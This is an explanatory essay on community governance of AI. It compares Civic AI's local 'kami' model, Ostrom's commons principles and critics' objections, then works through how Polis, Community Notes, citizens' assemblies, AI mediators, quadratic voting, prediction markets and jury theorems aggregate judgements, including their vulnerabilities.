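Suppose the assistant wrongly records that a client refused her medicine, and the client's daughter presses the appeal button. Under Civic AI's deadlines, she gets an answer within 48 hours for an urgent case, 7 days for an ordinary one and 30 days for a complex one. Staff correct the record, explain publicly what went wrong, and add a test to keep the error from happening again. If errors become common, the board pauses the assistant and care workers go back to writing their own notes.

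The flood chatbot shuts down after six weeks. The city's housing office receives its maps, tests and institutional records, but not individuals' private conversations. Staff rehearse handovers twice a year, and no system may run without a current signed report on its compliance.

Home care, unlike a flood, has no natural end date. Civic AI answers that the provider's duty of care continues after the software is retired. But a provider that depends on the assistant every day may renew it each year without much thought, and its staff may lose the habit of working without it. The planned ending is therefore most convincing for temporary jobs, while the rehearsals matter more for permanent ones because they show whether people could still manage if the board switched the system off.

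### What Tang and Green have built so far

The rule-making stage has a precedent. Green (2026), in *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI*, describes how more than 100 people from Britain's long-term care sector wrote a definition of responsible AI between February 2024 and March 2025. They included people who receive care, unpaid carers, care workers, technology companies and policymakers. Working groups met three to five times, and more than 50 participants then met in person to settle the text. They agreed that AI should support people's independence and dignity and should not replace human contact. They also published the issues they couldn't resolve, including mistrust between care recipients and institutions and the cost of putting the principles into practice.

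The collaboration shows that people with unequal power can agree on principles for a technology, but not that the principles change the care anyone receives. The resulting article, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care*, is a "Personal View" that proposes the definition as a starting point. Technology companies in the group wrote a voluntary pledge. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute was working with FamTech.org, an American technology hub for the care economy, on minimum standards that outsiders could hold companies to.

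There is also working software called Dedicate, an assistant that Green's institute built for family carers in England. It draws on material from support organisations, and when Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast, it replied that it didn't know. A kami needs to be this narrow, but the institute built Dedicate before Green and Tang began working together, so it is more a forerunner of the six principles than a trial of them.

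Tang (2026) also describes running a kami on a small computer during a flight, without an internet connection. Tang and a collaborator, Tenzin Yangtso, made it from their own writings and arguments. This shows that a kami can run locally, but the two friends own the hardware and wrote the material, so they don't need an appeals process. Governing something for people who didn't choose the kami would be a harder test.

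Even a kami on a local machine usually depends on a language model that somebody else trained. Tang proposes making the models replaceable, so that no supplier can exploit a community's dependence on it. This protects the community if there are several good models to choose from. In *Democratization*, Tang (2026) accepts that owning the computers is not enough, since a country can fill its servers with Taiwanese chips and still run models that reflect the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing.

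### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

An earlier version of Civic AI calls for "Ostrom-style" polycentric governance. The political economist Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel memorial prize for her work on shared resources. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that herders who share a pasture would ruin it. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only 2 of the damage and gains 8, while the group loses 10. If every herder keeps adding cows for this reason, the pasture is soon bare.

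Ostrom found that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone, whereas many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems belonged to defined communities with their own rules. Some of these had lasted for centuries, and others had failed. She drew eight *design principles* from the differences between them, which Eduardo Garrido-Merchán restates for AI in a 2026 paper. Civic AI has a rough counterpart for most of these principles.

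| Ostrom's principle | What it requires | Nearest counterpart in Civic AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | A stated purpose and community for each kami |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the place and match what users contribute | A local contract; payment for local knowledge |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Assemblies whose advice managers must follow or answer |
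| Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to users | Records of decisions; tests written by the community |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the offence | Withheld pay, probation, compensation from set-aside funds |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Appeals with deadlines |
| Right to organise | Governments let users make their own rules | None within the contract; it depends on the law |
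| Nested enterprises | Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Agreements between kamis; problems go up a level only when necessary |

Irrigation around Valencia, in eastern Spain, shows how nested levels work. Farmers' associations run the canals, divide the water within each one and check that members take only their share. Above them, a water court called the Tribunal de las Aguas settles disputes and upholds the basic rules. It has met on Thursday mornings outside the city's cathedral for at least five centuries. In the home-care case, the provider's board would deal with a bad note about medicine, while a body for the whole sector might handle a fault that affected fifty providers using the same software.

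Later reviews mostly support Ostrom's design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and concluded that the principles were well supported. It recommended splitting three of them in two, for instance by separating the boundaries of the group from those of the resource. *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (Baggio and colleagues, 2016) compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Fit with local conditions mattered in all three settings, as did a fair match between what people put in and what they took out. Clear membership mattered more for mobile resources such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones.

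Both reviews rely on cases that researchers chose to write up, and communities that adopt good rules may already have more trust or money. The evidence therefore supports the principles better as a description of lasting institutions than as a way to create them. Randomised trials of community monitoring test one of the principles more directly.

### Do the principles work among strangers?

The home-care provider resembles Ostrom's communities in that it knows who its clients and workers are, they can meet, and they suffer if the assistant is bad. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is very different because its users don't know one another and can't see how others use it, and there are far too many of them for most to take part in changing its rules.

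It also matters who is harmed by misuse. Fishers who take too much will eventually have fewer fish, but a fraudster who uses a model to write scam messages doesn't share the victims' losses. If only the model's users made its rules, they would have little reason to protect those victims, who may never have used it. Collective choice would have to include people outside that group, who are hard to identify in advance.

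Shared resources also differ in whether one person's use leaves less for others. Water used by one farmer is not available to the next, but copying a model's parameters doesn't use them up. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued that knowledge can still need commons-style governance, because too little work may go into storing, checking and documenting it. For shared models and data, then, the difficulty is often getting people to contribute rather than stopping them from taking too much. Computing power is more like water, since a chip running one laboratory's job can't run another's at the same time.

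Some principles carry over better than others. Strangers can use a quick, cheap appeals process, and matching benefits to contributions matters to anyone who has to pay for a shared computer. Boundaries and sanctions require someone to control access, so they are hard to apply to open-weight models.

### Which AI projects already count as commons?

Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the fullest attempt to apply Ostrom's ideas to the whole AI industry. It sorts projects by what people share (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, or energy) and by which of her eight principles their institutions follow.

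For data, he includes trusts, whose trustees have a legal duty to the people the data describe, and cooperatives, whose members control the data much as members control a credit union. He also includes the CARE principles, which assert Indigenous peoples' collective control over data about them. His main example for models is BigScience, an international collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputer time. For computing power, he lists the United States' National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC.

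The last two don't fit the category well. They are publicly funded programmes that give researchers access to computers, but access alone doesn't let researchers change the rules, and the government keeps its authority. Garrido-Merchán himself says that collective choice is what most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator.

His scheme helps find such gaps, but it classifies institutions and doesn't measure whether they make good decisions. He also lists the main threats to these institutions, including members who take without contributing, a shortage of computing power, and "openwashing", in which companies present themselves as open but offer little openness in practice.

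### An older distrust of scale

Some of these ideas are older than Ostrom's work. Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest writing in the 1970s, argued that tools can grow until people can't live without them. He called this a *radical monopoly*. Cars, for example, spread cities out until walking becomes impractical, and competition between carmakers does nothing to help pedestrians. Illich wanted to keep technology below a threshold, and he proposed limiting vehicles to 15 miles per hour so that cars would not displace bicycles. The American social theorist Murray Bookchin proposed that the residents of each municipality meet in an assembly, debate and decide by majority vote. Municipalities would form federations to handle regional matters, but final authority would remain local. Civic AI also treats dependence as a danger, but it would give local bodies less authority than Bookchin proposed, because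 it relies on national law for rights and for rules that let people change suppliers.

### Chalmers's objections

Chalmers argues in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* that much of this tradition stops working at scale. He criticises groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. He says activists in this movement want communities to take authority over AI from companies and regulators and to build small models on infrastructure they own. Civic AI is a less extreme example, since Tang works with several of the large laboratories, but its published answers to critics address many of the same objections.

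Chalmers asks which community should govern. Bookchin could assume that a community was a place, but the people affected by an AI system may live anywhere. Even the home-care provider has clients, relatives, workers and taxpayers with different interests. Civic AI acknowledges that it hasn't settled who draws the boundaries of "local" or who may refer a problem to a higher level. It also relies on people being able to leave, which is little help to a frail client with only one provider nearby.

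He also doubts that the people who turn up will represent the rest. Meetings on technology tend to attract activists, academics and people who take part in consultations for a living. Civic AI proposes paying participants, providing childcare and translation, and publishing which groups are missing. Organisers can also choose people by lot, as Taiwan did for its assembly on scam advertisements. The British care project issued an open invitation instead, so it is more exposed to this criticism, although it tried to give care recipients equal standing.

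Small-scale governance still needs somebody to pay for computers, set technical standards, settle disputes between communities and stop richer companies from taking over. Chalmers argues that communities lack the funds, skills and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement. Civic AI proposes attaching conditions to existing government spending on AI, making suppliers set aside money for compensation, and publicly funding open-weight models and research computing. Small projects could share insurance.

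These are plausible sources of money, but relying on them means accepting much of his point. Most of them need a government that can tax or impose conditions on suppliers. Suppliers would also pass on some of the cost, and participants in the care project already worried about whether everyone could afford AI systems. Civic AI argues that public participation saves money by avoiding long disputes, but it does not fully compare the costs.

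Finally, Chalmers says that a world of small models would give up benefits that only large ones can provide, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold is a specialised system, so it is better evidence for the value of well-funded laboratories than for that of general-purpose models. Civic AI expects progress on a goal like curing cancer to come from several specialised systems, one simulating proteins while another helps clinics share knowledge. It says less about who would pay for the most expensive of them.

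Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* goes further and claims that specialised systems are technically better than general ones. It relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no single algorithm is best at every class of problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, so it doesn't rule out one system that does well on most of the tasks people care about. The essay's political argument is stronger, because a community can check a narrow system against its purpose more easily than a general one.

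### Professional bodies, insurers and purchasers

Chalmers's own alternative also comes from Ostrom, along with Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who admired the voluntary associations of nineteenth-century America. He wants existing institutions to govern the use of AI in the fields they know. Oncologists learn how an AI tool behaves in cancer care by using it, and a central regulator can't have that knowledge in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on tools its members think are unsafe. An insurer could charge doctors more if they ignored professional norms, and a hospital's purchasing officer could refuse to buy a system that didn't meet them. AI companies would then have to satisfy many separate institutions instead of just winning over one regulator.

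Using existing bodies has practical advantages over building new assemblies, because these bodies already have money and expertise, and a company loses sales if it ignores them.

But professionals have interests of their own. A reader commented on the Cosmos Institute essay that taxi drivers might declare self-driving cars unsafe because they feared for their jobs. Ostrom's farmers both used the water and suffered if it ran out. In cancer care, the oncologist uses the tool but the patient bears most of the harm, and a board of oncologists may give patients no vote. Chalmers's scheme is therefore stronger on expertise than on collective choice. Civic AI's appeals and community-written tests would fill part of that gap.

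He accepts that none of these checks can break up the small group of companies that build frontier AI. He says states would still need to act, sometimes together, to protect the companies' model parameters from theft and set limits on dangerous capabilities. A hospital can decline to buy a model, but that doesn't stop a laboratory from training it. Purchasers could use what power they have on behalf of the people affected. For instance, a local council that pays for home care could refuse any AI assistant whose contract gives clients no way to appeal.

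## How do collective intelligence systems turn many judgements into one decision?

If a home-care provider asks its clients, their relatives and its care workers what an AI assistant may do, it will get hundreds of different answers, and somebody has to turn them into one contract. Software can sort people's votes on short statements or their ratings of proposed texts. A small group can discuss the question and vote, or a language model can draft a compromise. People can also show how strongly they hold a view by spending credits or money on it.

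### Polis

Polis is open-source software for consulting large groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) explains how Polis works, using the software's source code and the records of 119 consultations.

An organiser writes opening statements and invites people to take part. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements but can't reply to other people's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into two to five groups. It then picks out the statements that set the groups apart and those that win support across them. Supporters call the statements with cross-group support "group-informed consensus", according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025).

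Suppose eight people vote on four statements about the home-care assistant:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cai | Dev | Eve | Fay | Gus | Hal | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The assistant should draft every visit note | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | 5 |
| 2. Care workers should write every note themselves | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | 3 |
| 3. Clients should be able to correct any note | + | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | 5 |
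| 4. Managers may use the notes to shorten visits | − | − | − | − | + | − | − | − | 1 |

The first two statements split the voters into a group of five (Ana to Eve) and a group of three (Fay to Hal). Statements 1 and 3 each have five supporters, so a simple count can't separate them. But statement 1 has the support of everyone in the first group and no one in the second, while statement 3 has 60% of the first group and 67% of the second. Multiplying the groups' rates gives 0 for statement 1 and 0.4 for statement 3, so statement 3 ranks higher. (Polis adjusts the rates for small numbers, so its score for statement 1 would be low but not exactly zero.)

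Seven of the eight also reject statement 4, but fewer people might see it in a real consultation. Polis picks the next statement at random, giving more weight to statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everybody accepted has 121 times the weight of one that everybody rejected, if the two are otherwise alike. An objection therefore gets more exposure if its author words it as something to agree with, such as "Managers must not use the notes to shorten visits". A software fault switched these weights off between March 2025 and July 2026.

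The groups also depend partly on the software. Polis can't choose fewer than two groups, so it will divide even a public that mostly agrees. Each recalculation starts from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without that history, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 consultations. Neither number is necessarily right, but a report that "the public falls into two camps" should come with a second analysis.

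Polis has been used with groups of very different sizes. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* describes a nationwide consultation in Finland with more than 18,000 participants. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports a Taiwanese round in December 2024 with 104 online voters, followed by a workshop for 44 self-selected participants. There is less evidence on whether participants think the output represents them. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

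### Community Notes

Community Notes applies bridging to corrections on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot version showed the note with the most helpful ratings, and that contributors tended to favour notes by people on their own political side.

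The current system estimates how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Here μ is the average rating across the whole system. The rater intercept measures how generously a person usually rates. The viewpoints are positions on a scale that the software works out from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoints is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the approval left after accounting for the other terms, and a note appears only if its intercept is high.

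Suppose μ is 0.5, a "helpful" rating counts as 1, and a "not helpful" rating counts as 0. Suppose also that raters are neither generous nor harsh, and that each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1.

| Note | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Average rating | Note viewpoint | Note intercept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 people, all "helpful" | 10 people, all "not helpful" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
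| B | 50 people, averaging 0.7 | 50 people, averaging 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

Note A has the higher average, but viewpoint explains all of its support, since 0.5 + 0.5 gives 1 for one side and 0.5 − 0.5 gives 0 for the other. Its intercept is therefore zero, and would stay zero if another thousand raters at +1 liked it. Note B's appeal doesn't depend on side, so it counts towards the note's intercept. The real software estimates all these numbers together and shrinks them towards zero. For *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, for instance, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) had to run it on the programme's whole history to score their notes.

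The Community Notes that researchers have checked are mostly accurate. One study found that 97% of a set of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another found that reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. Both figures come from the literature review in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The accuracy figure is for a single subject, and neither figure covers misleading posts that never got a note.

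Speed is a bigger problem. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, but half of a typical post's reposts happen within about 6 hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. Almost 88% of those notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

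Few of the posts whose accuracy users question display a note. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to fact-check in January and February 2026. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of them, and only 3.3% displayed one. These figures overstate the gap, because Grok judged about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, and those needed no correction. For *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) compared about 2,250 posts on vaccines with survey ratings of how hard each claim was to check. The harder claims were less likely to get a displayed note. They attribute this to raters avoiding the effort. If they are right, the system works worst on plausible falsehoods, which are the most likely to fool people.

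Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while people still rate them. A year later, 86% more notes were being displayed each day, according to Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs the programme. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, so although the raters still share authority over which notes appear, one company now drafts most of the notes they approve.

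An outside field test, Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), was less favourable. Raters rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones, but a larger share of the human notes was displayed. The AI notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which makes their quality hard to judge from these figures.

More drafts also mean more work for volunteers, since a note needs about ten ratings to appear. Arora and colleagues found that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%. They suggest reusing approved notes when a claim comes up again. Of 340 claims with notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, a rival network, and nearly half of the matching posts came after the note had been approved. Their automatic matcher was right about 73% of the time, so without human checks roughly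 one reused note in four would appear under the wrong post.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly involves far fewer people but requires much more from each of them. Organisers invite people at random and ask volunteers for details such as age and region. They then draw lots within each category until the assembly matches the population, a method known as *stratified selection*. If 30% of adults are over 60 but half of the volunteers are, people over 60 still get only 30% of the seats. Members hear evidence and question experts, discuss the issue in small groups, and vote on recommendations. According to Tang's essay *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the organisers of Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements sent 200,000 text messages and seated 447 people matched by age, education, region and occupation, who met in groups of ten.

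Stratified selection corrects only for the traits that organisers measure. Suppose half the population trusts the government, and 6% of those people accept the invitation but only 2% of the others do. Three-quarters of the volunteers will then trust the government, and balancing them by age and region may do little to change that. Organisers can ask about trust as well, but they can't ask about every attitude that makes people more willing to volunteer.

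Chance can also decide a close vote. If the public is evenly divided, more than a third of random assemblies of 100 people will split at least 55 to 45 one way or the other. A narrow vote is therefore weak evidence of what a majority of the public would choose after the same process.

Assemblies are slow, and most people never get a seat. Austria's national climate assembly in 2022 took six weekends. Its organisers also ran five Polis conversations, in which more than 5,000 people gave the members their views. Combining the two methods lets more people contribute, though the members still decide what to do with those contributions.

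### AI mediators

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses AI to write a statement that a divided group can support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
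3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots in an election and shows the group the winner or the leading few.
5. People rank what they see and write criticisms. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the group votes again.

The election can use the Schulze method, under which a draft wins if it would beat every other draft in a two-way vote. Suppose two people prefer draft X, then Y, then Z, two others prefer Z, then Y, then X, and a fifth prefers Y, then X, then Z. Y is a compromise that only one person ranks first, but it wins because it would beat both X and Z by three votes to two.

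The main trial, published in 2024, took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 British residents, according to Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). About 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The developers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinion roughly in proportion, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

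The developers ran the trial themselves, with small groups that spent about 15 minutes on each question. They showed that people liked the statements and moved closer together, but not that the groups reached better decisions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that the Habermas Machine's goal of finding the most acceptable wording may conflict with deliberation itself, in which people work out what they think by answering one another. Participants write to the machine and not to each other.

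Later research has examined whether people want such a mediator. Sharoff describes a study that found some groups much less willing to accept AI-assisted deliberation, although participants were only told about it and saw no AI output. If those groups stay away, even a perfectly fair mediator will produce an unrepresentative statement.

Official uses of AI in consultation are often more modest. Bertelsmann Stiftung and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed 50 cases from 22 countries in which AI did tasks such as sorting comments, translating and moderating. In Cambridge, a tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses, but this doesn't show that the analysis was faithful to what people wrote.

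*Habermolt* (2026) proposes a bigger change, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that an AI mediator can read thousands of opinions in seconds, while people still have to find time to write, read and come back. But people who don't check what their representative says may never learn that it has misrepresented their views.

### Quadratic voting

A yes-or-no vote counts a mild preference as much as a desperate one. Under *quadratic voting*, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, everyone receives the same budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits. With 100 credits, a person could cast:

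- 10 votes on one issue (100 credits)
- 8 votes on one issue and 6 on another (64 + 36)
- 5 votes on each of four issues (4 × 25)

In quadratic voting, the total cost is the square of the number of votes, so a person's first vote on an issue costs 1 credit and their tenth costs 19. People should stop buying votes once the next one is worth less to them than the credits, so the number they buy should roughly reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose eight relatives each cast one vote for fewer home visits, and one client who depends on the visits casts nine votes against. The client spends 81 credits and wins nine to eight. In an ordinary vote, the client would have lost eight to one.

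The rule fails if one person can pose as several. A person with 100 credits gets 10 votes on an issue, but if they split those credits evenly among four accounts, they get 5 votes from each, or 20 in total. If every new account also comes with its own 100 credits, four accounts get 40 votes.

Voters can gain in the same way by cooperating. Suppose Ana cares only about visits and Ben only about data privacy. Voting separately, each casts 10 votes for their own cause. If they both agree to cast 7 votes for each cause, they spend 98 credits apiece and each cause gets 14 votes. Neither has lied about their identity, and organisers may never discover the agreement if the ballot is secret.

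In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank bills that were competing for money. A legislature suits this method better than an open online poll does because everybody knows who the members are, though members have plenty of chances to trade votes.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen. A contract might pay £1 if criminals use a certain AI model in a major cyberattack within a year, and nothing otherwise. Somebody who thinks the chance is 30% can expect to gain by buying at any price below 30p, and their buying pushes the price up. The price is therefore a rough group forecast that gives more weight to people who stake more money.

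Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls over five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) replied that a raw poll measures opinion on the day it is taken and isn't a forecast. Once they adjusted the polls for the usual shifts in opinion before election day, the polls did better than the market.

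The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing by such markets, a system he calls *futarchy*. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and traders would forecast it under each policy. Bets on any policy the government rejected would be cancelled and the stakes returned.

Suppose the measure is the average of a prosperity score and a safety score, and the choice is whether to release a model now or hold it back for six months.

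| Policy | Forecast prosperity | Forecast safety | Equal weights | Prosperity weighted at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 80 | 44 | 62 | 71 |
| Hold back | 60 | 72 | 66 | 63 |

With equal weights, the government holds the model back. If prosperity counts for three-quarters of the measure, the government releases the model on the same forecasts. Even if traders get every number in the first two columns right, their forecasts don't determine which weights to use. Hanson leaves that choice to politics, so futarchy collects information from many people but uses it to pursue a single measure, which makes it a form of centralised optimisation. It could therefore go wrong in the same way as the German foresters' pursuit of timber.

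The forecasts can also mislead. If governments hold models back mostly after receiving alarming news, traders will expect a bad year whenever a model is held back, and the price will make delay look harmful even if it helps. Markets are also poorly suited to the worst risks, because nobody expects to collect on a bet that civilisation will collapse.

### Fake participants, agenda control and lost minorities

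Language models make it easy to invent participants. A campaign can now produce a thousand differently worded comments, so checking for repeated phrases no longer exposes it. Polis is especially vulnerable because it prioritises easy access over identity checks. It recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can vote again as a new participant.

Bridging makes it harder to win by numbers alone, but it also gives anyone running fake accounts a reason to pose as the other side. Suppose the table of votes on the home-care assistant had three more accounts, which copied Fay, Gus and Hal on statements 1 and 2 but rejected statement 3. The software would probably put them in the same group, where support for statement 3 would fall from 67% to 33%. The statement's score would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, even though no real person had changed their mind. Community Notes requires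 a verified phone number and six months on X. But Wack and colleagues cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which coordinated raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could completely suppress helpful notes on chosen subjects.

Assemblies are better protected, since organisers invite the members and can meet them in person. In a prediction market, a manipulator at least has to risk money, though the risk may be worth taking if the market price decides whether a valuable product can be sold. Online methods could require proof that each account belongs to a different person, as Tang's essay suggests. But such checks create new surveillance risks and may deter the people a consultation most needs to hear from.

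Organisers can also shape the result by deciding what people may vote on. In the Polis consultations that Gelauff studied, organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening the consultation. They later rejected participants' statements, typically between 14% and 30% of them. The share across all the consultations combined was 45%, but a few very large ones raised that figure. Some rejections will have removed duplicates or abuse, but Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to their statements. An assembly's organisers have similar power when they choose the question and the experts.

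A platform's rules can do the same thing. X doesn't allow a note to be displayed if it confirms that a post is accurate, however many people find the note helpful. Readers therefore see when the crowd judges a post misleading, but never when it judges a doubted post accurate. Volunteers had nevertheless written 2,981 confirming notes on the posts that Wack and Warren examined.

Minority views can disappear even when the organisers are careful. Bridging gives a low score to anything that matters to only one group. In the home-care example, three of the eight people want care workers to write every note, and a summary of the common ground would leave that out. Polis may also merge a small third group into one of two large ones. *Habermolt* contrasts Polis with the Habermas Machine because Polis at least shows where people disagree, which the Habermas Machine's single agreed statement may not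 do.

One remedy is to publish the disagreement along with the result. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) proposes a way to use AI in designing public spaces that includes a register of the objections that remain after discussion. These objections limit what planners may do with the AI's output. The home-care provider could keep its own register to avoid forcing one answer on everybody. For example, the assistant could draft notes for most clients, while care workers write them for those who object.

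## When does a group judge better than an individual or a leader?

A home-care provider needs longer to consult a hundred people about an assistant than to ask one good manager, so it needs a reason to expect a better answer. In theory, a group can outdo its members if they are right more often than not and make different mistakes. Experiments show that groups often do so on questions with known answers. But a shared source of information, a dominant member or the wrong kind of conversation can lead everybody into the same mistake.

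### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated how often a majority vote would settle a yes-or-no question correctly. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a new AI model can write a working cyberattack. Each is right 55% of the time, and their mistakes are *independent*, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority will then be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it will be right 99.9% of the time.

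By the same arithmetic, a badly informed group judges worse than a single member. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

A single expert who is right 90% of the time would still be more accurate than the 101 voters, and it would take about 163 such voters to match the expert. Adding weaker judges to a strong one can also reduce accuracy. If the expert votes alongside two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls such differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups judge better.

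The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but argues that we can't identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could fairly object to being ruled by them. His argument is more convincing for a national election than for a narrow technical question on which people have track records.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but their judgments still aren't independent if they have all read the same misleading report. Suppose the evidence is sound in 75% of cases, where each voter is right 60% of the time, and misleading in the other 25%, where each is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is then right 55% of the time overall, and a majority of 101 voters is right 74% of the time. Adding voters can't raise that above 75%, the share of cases in which the evidence is sound. In the dispute over Fable 5, much of the public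 evidence came from Anthropic's own tests, so a thousand outside judges might all have made the same error.

### The diversity identity

When people estimate a number, a formula popularised by the social scientist Scott Page shows how much averaging helps:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

*Diversity* here means the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the group's own average. Suppose that the true answer is 100:

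| Guesses | Group's average | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Group's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120, 130, 140 | 130 | 967 | 67 | 900 |
| 80, 70, 140 | 96.7 | 967 | 956 | 11 |

Suppose two groups of three people each estimate a number, and the members of each group miss by 20, 30 and 40. In the first group everyone guesses too high, so averaging their guesses removes only 7% of the mean squared error. In the second, some guess too high and others too low, so the errors almost cancel out.

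Diversity can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But the group can still do worse than its best member. In the first group, the person who guessed 120 was closer than the group was. Adding variety for its own sake doesn't help either. A fourth guess of 200 would raise the first group's diversity from 67 to 969, but also its squared error from 900 to 2,256.

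### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Page and the economist Lu Hong went further, claiming to have proved that a varied group of problem-solvers, picked at random, can outperform a group of the best individuals.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the theorem's conditions. There are four possible solutions, worth between 0.25 and 1, and three solvers who each try to improve on whatever solution they start from:

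| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If every starting point is equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two average 0.69 each. A team of identical copies of solver 1 also averages 0.75, because any copy that starts at a or b gets stuck at b. Solvers 2 and 3 are weaker alone, but together they always reach at least c and average 0.81. A team of all three always reaches d.

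Hong and Page's theorem extends this to larger groups. It assumes an endless supply of copies of each solver, so the group of top performers contains only copies of the best one. A large enough random group contains somebody who can make progress wherever the others are stuck.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments "fundamentally flawed" and, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, accused Hong and Page of misusing mathematics. She pointed out that their proof needs an unstated condition, that no two solutions are equally good. She also argued that the repaired theorem expresses a simple fact in complicated language, and that random selection explained the success of the diverse groups in their computer simulations. Replies by Daniel Kuehn (2017) and Daniel Singer (2019) focused on the simulations. Singer argued that diversity, not randomness, explained the result.

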